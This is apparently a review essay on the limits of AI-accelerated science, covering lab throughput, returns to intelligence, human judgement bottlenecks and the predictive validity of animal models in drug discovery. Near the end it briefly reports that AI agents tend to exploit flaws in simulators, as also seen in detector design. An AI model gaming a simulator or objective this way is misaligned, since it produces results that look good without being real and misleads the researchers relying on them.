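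An acceleration factor, which counts experiments, can therefore be very different from the time saved. An automated laboratory's throughput can also overstate the time saved. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a chemistry platform that ran 688 experiments in eight days, up to 16 at a time. A person would take about half a day for each, so the platform was about 40 times as productive. But if it always ran 16 at once, parallel work accounts for a factor of 16, and faster, round-the-clock work accounts for a factor of less than three. A project in which every experiment depended on the last would gain only from the faster, round-the-clock work.

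### How much more intelligence could add

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists several factors that could limit the gains from intelligence in the same way, including data, the speed of the physical world and people's willingness to change. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, but thinks AI will find ways round many of them over time.

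His estimate for biology is that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, running as millions of copies, could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing. Better thinking could make such discoveries ten times as frequent, because:

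- the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck;
- many could have come years earlier, since biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes;
- many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so money was not what was missing.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Successful scientists also attract better students and equipment, which helps them succeed again. Biologists spent part of those 25 years finding out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which took experiments as well as thought. The list also leaves out projects that looked unpromising and came to nothing. Agrawal and colleagues add that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimistic forecasts help them raise money.

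Amodei doesn't expect a 100-fold speed-up, because experiments take time and scientists have to run them one after another to learn what can't be deduced. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade than to 100 years of progress in a single year. Running more projects in parallel can increase total output, but each sequence of experiments still takes time.

He also thinks that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The formula for sample size supports this. A trial needs about 390 patients per group to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 25 to detect one of 0.8. Choosing a better drug to test can therefore shorten a trial more than any improvement in how doctors run it. AI could also make trials longer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that treatments aimed at ever narrower groups would leave fewer eligible patients for each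 trial, so recruiting enough of them would take longer.

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human judgement limits how much AI can speed up work. In the model, a fixed share of the decisions in any task is new to the AI, and a person has to make them. If that share is 10%, a tenth of the human effort remains even with an instant and flawless AI, so people can get at most ten times as much done. More copies of the AI don't help when each insight depends on the one before. Liang considers this compatible with Amodei's forecast, and thinks it explains why a century of progress would take years rather than months. The model covers only mental work, so physical delays would add further time.

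As Liang acknowledges, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model also assumes that the AI doesn't learn during a task, and Liang says that such learning is the most likely way for the result to fail. The premise that people must make the new decisions is uncertain when the decisions are about which experiments to run. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on past results did at least as well as specialists at predicting which research ideas would work, though on a small sample.

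*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* assumes the opposite, that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. The limits then become choosing what to test, gaining access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and getting decisions from accountable institutions. One could object that such an AI would also be better at choosing tests and checking evidence. The paper accepts this but argues, as titotal did in reply to Yudkowsky, that reasoning can't replace a missing measurement. This supports the sceptic's claim that tests are scarce, but AI could still choose those tests much better than people do.

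The paper also shows how fast a field can move when it needs no laboratory. Mathematicians keep a public 126-entry table of the largest known networks of a certain kind. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors announced 192 new records, which changed 80 of the entries. This coincided with the spread of AI systems for mathematics, although the paper does not claim that they caused it. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a computer can check a formal proof in seconds and estimate a material's stability in hours, but an attempt to make the material can take months.

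### When a laboratory model predicts patients poorly

The savings described so far depend on experiments testing what researchers want to know. In medicine, experiments often test a substitute, because researchers have to try a drug in cells or mice before they can try it in patients. Biologists call these cells or animals a model, and choosing one is part of experimental design because it determines the conditions of the test.

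Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define a model's predictive validity as the correlation its ranking of drug candidates would have with their ranking in a later, more definitive test if sample sizes were large. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They find that when good candidates are rare, a change of only 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in how efficiently researchers can run the tests.

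A simplified example shows why. Suppose researchers test many candidates in a model and take the one with the highest score to patients. If scores and patient results both follow bell curves, the winner's expected quality in patients is its score multiplied by the correlation:

| Correlation with patients | Candidates tested | Winner's expected score in the model | Winner's expected quality in patients |
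|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 23,000 | 4.05 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 2.70 | 1.62 |

Scores and quality are in standard deviations above the average candidate. If the correlation between them falls from 0.5 to 0.4, researchers must test 23 times as many candidates to find an equally good drug, and if it rises to 0.6, they need fewer than a fifth as many as at 0.5.

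An algorithm that chooses experiments efficiently can't make up for a poor animal model, because the drug it finds to work best in mice may not be the one that works best in patients. If results in mice and patients have a correlation of 0.4, even a perfectly measured result in mice provides only about 0.13 bits of information about the result in patients. Using more mice makes the measurement more precise but can't raise that limit.

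A poor model can also look successful for years. Suppose there is one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and that cell tests, animal tests and early trials each let through half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. After all three stages, one good candidate remains for every bad one. If the animal tests instead let good and bad candidates through equally often, ten bad ones remain for every good one. Scannell and Bosley point out that cell tests may predict animal results well without predicting patient results at all, and developers may discover this only in expensive trials.

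Scannell and Bosley offer this as a possible explanation for why new drugs became steadily more expensive to develop even as screening became cheaper. They suggest that the best models led to effective treatments, so researchers had less reason to keep using them, and the diseases left over were the ones with poor models. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured most of the correlations involved, but there is evidence that many models predict poorly. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that results in animals carry over to patients.

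These works leave open whether AI could choose better models. An AI could search old trials for drugs that also went through a particular animal test, and check how well that test predicted the trial outcomes. But telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 500 drugs with results from both the animal test and human trials, and few diseases have that many. The records are also skewed, because drugs that fail in animals rarely reach patients. An AI could instead reason from biology, for example by checking whether the relevant pathway works the same way in mice and people, though only patient data could confirm its conclusion.

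Amodei hopes that AI will develop more accurate animal and cell models, or simulations that make some experiments unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues think simulations can filter out weak candidates but can't replace real tests, partly because AI agents are good at exploiting a simulator's flaws. The same problem arose in detector design.

Laboratories may also have practical reasons to ignore better advice. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, built an AI system called Robin that looked for drugs to treat a common cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin proposed testing the drugs on cells taken directly from the retina, with the natural material those cells clear away. The scientists instead used a standard cell line and artificial beads, which were easier to obtain and quicker to use. That was the better choice if the time saved outweighed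 any loss of predictive validity, but that loss is hard to measure before the drugs reach patients.
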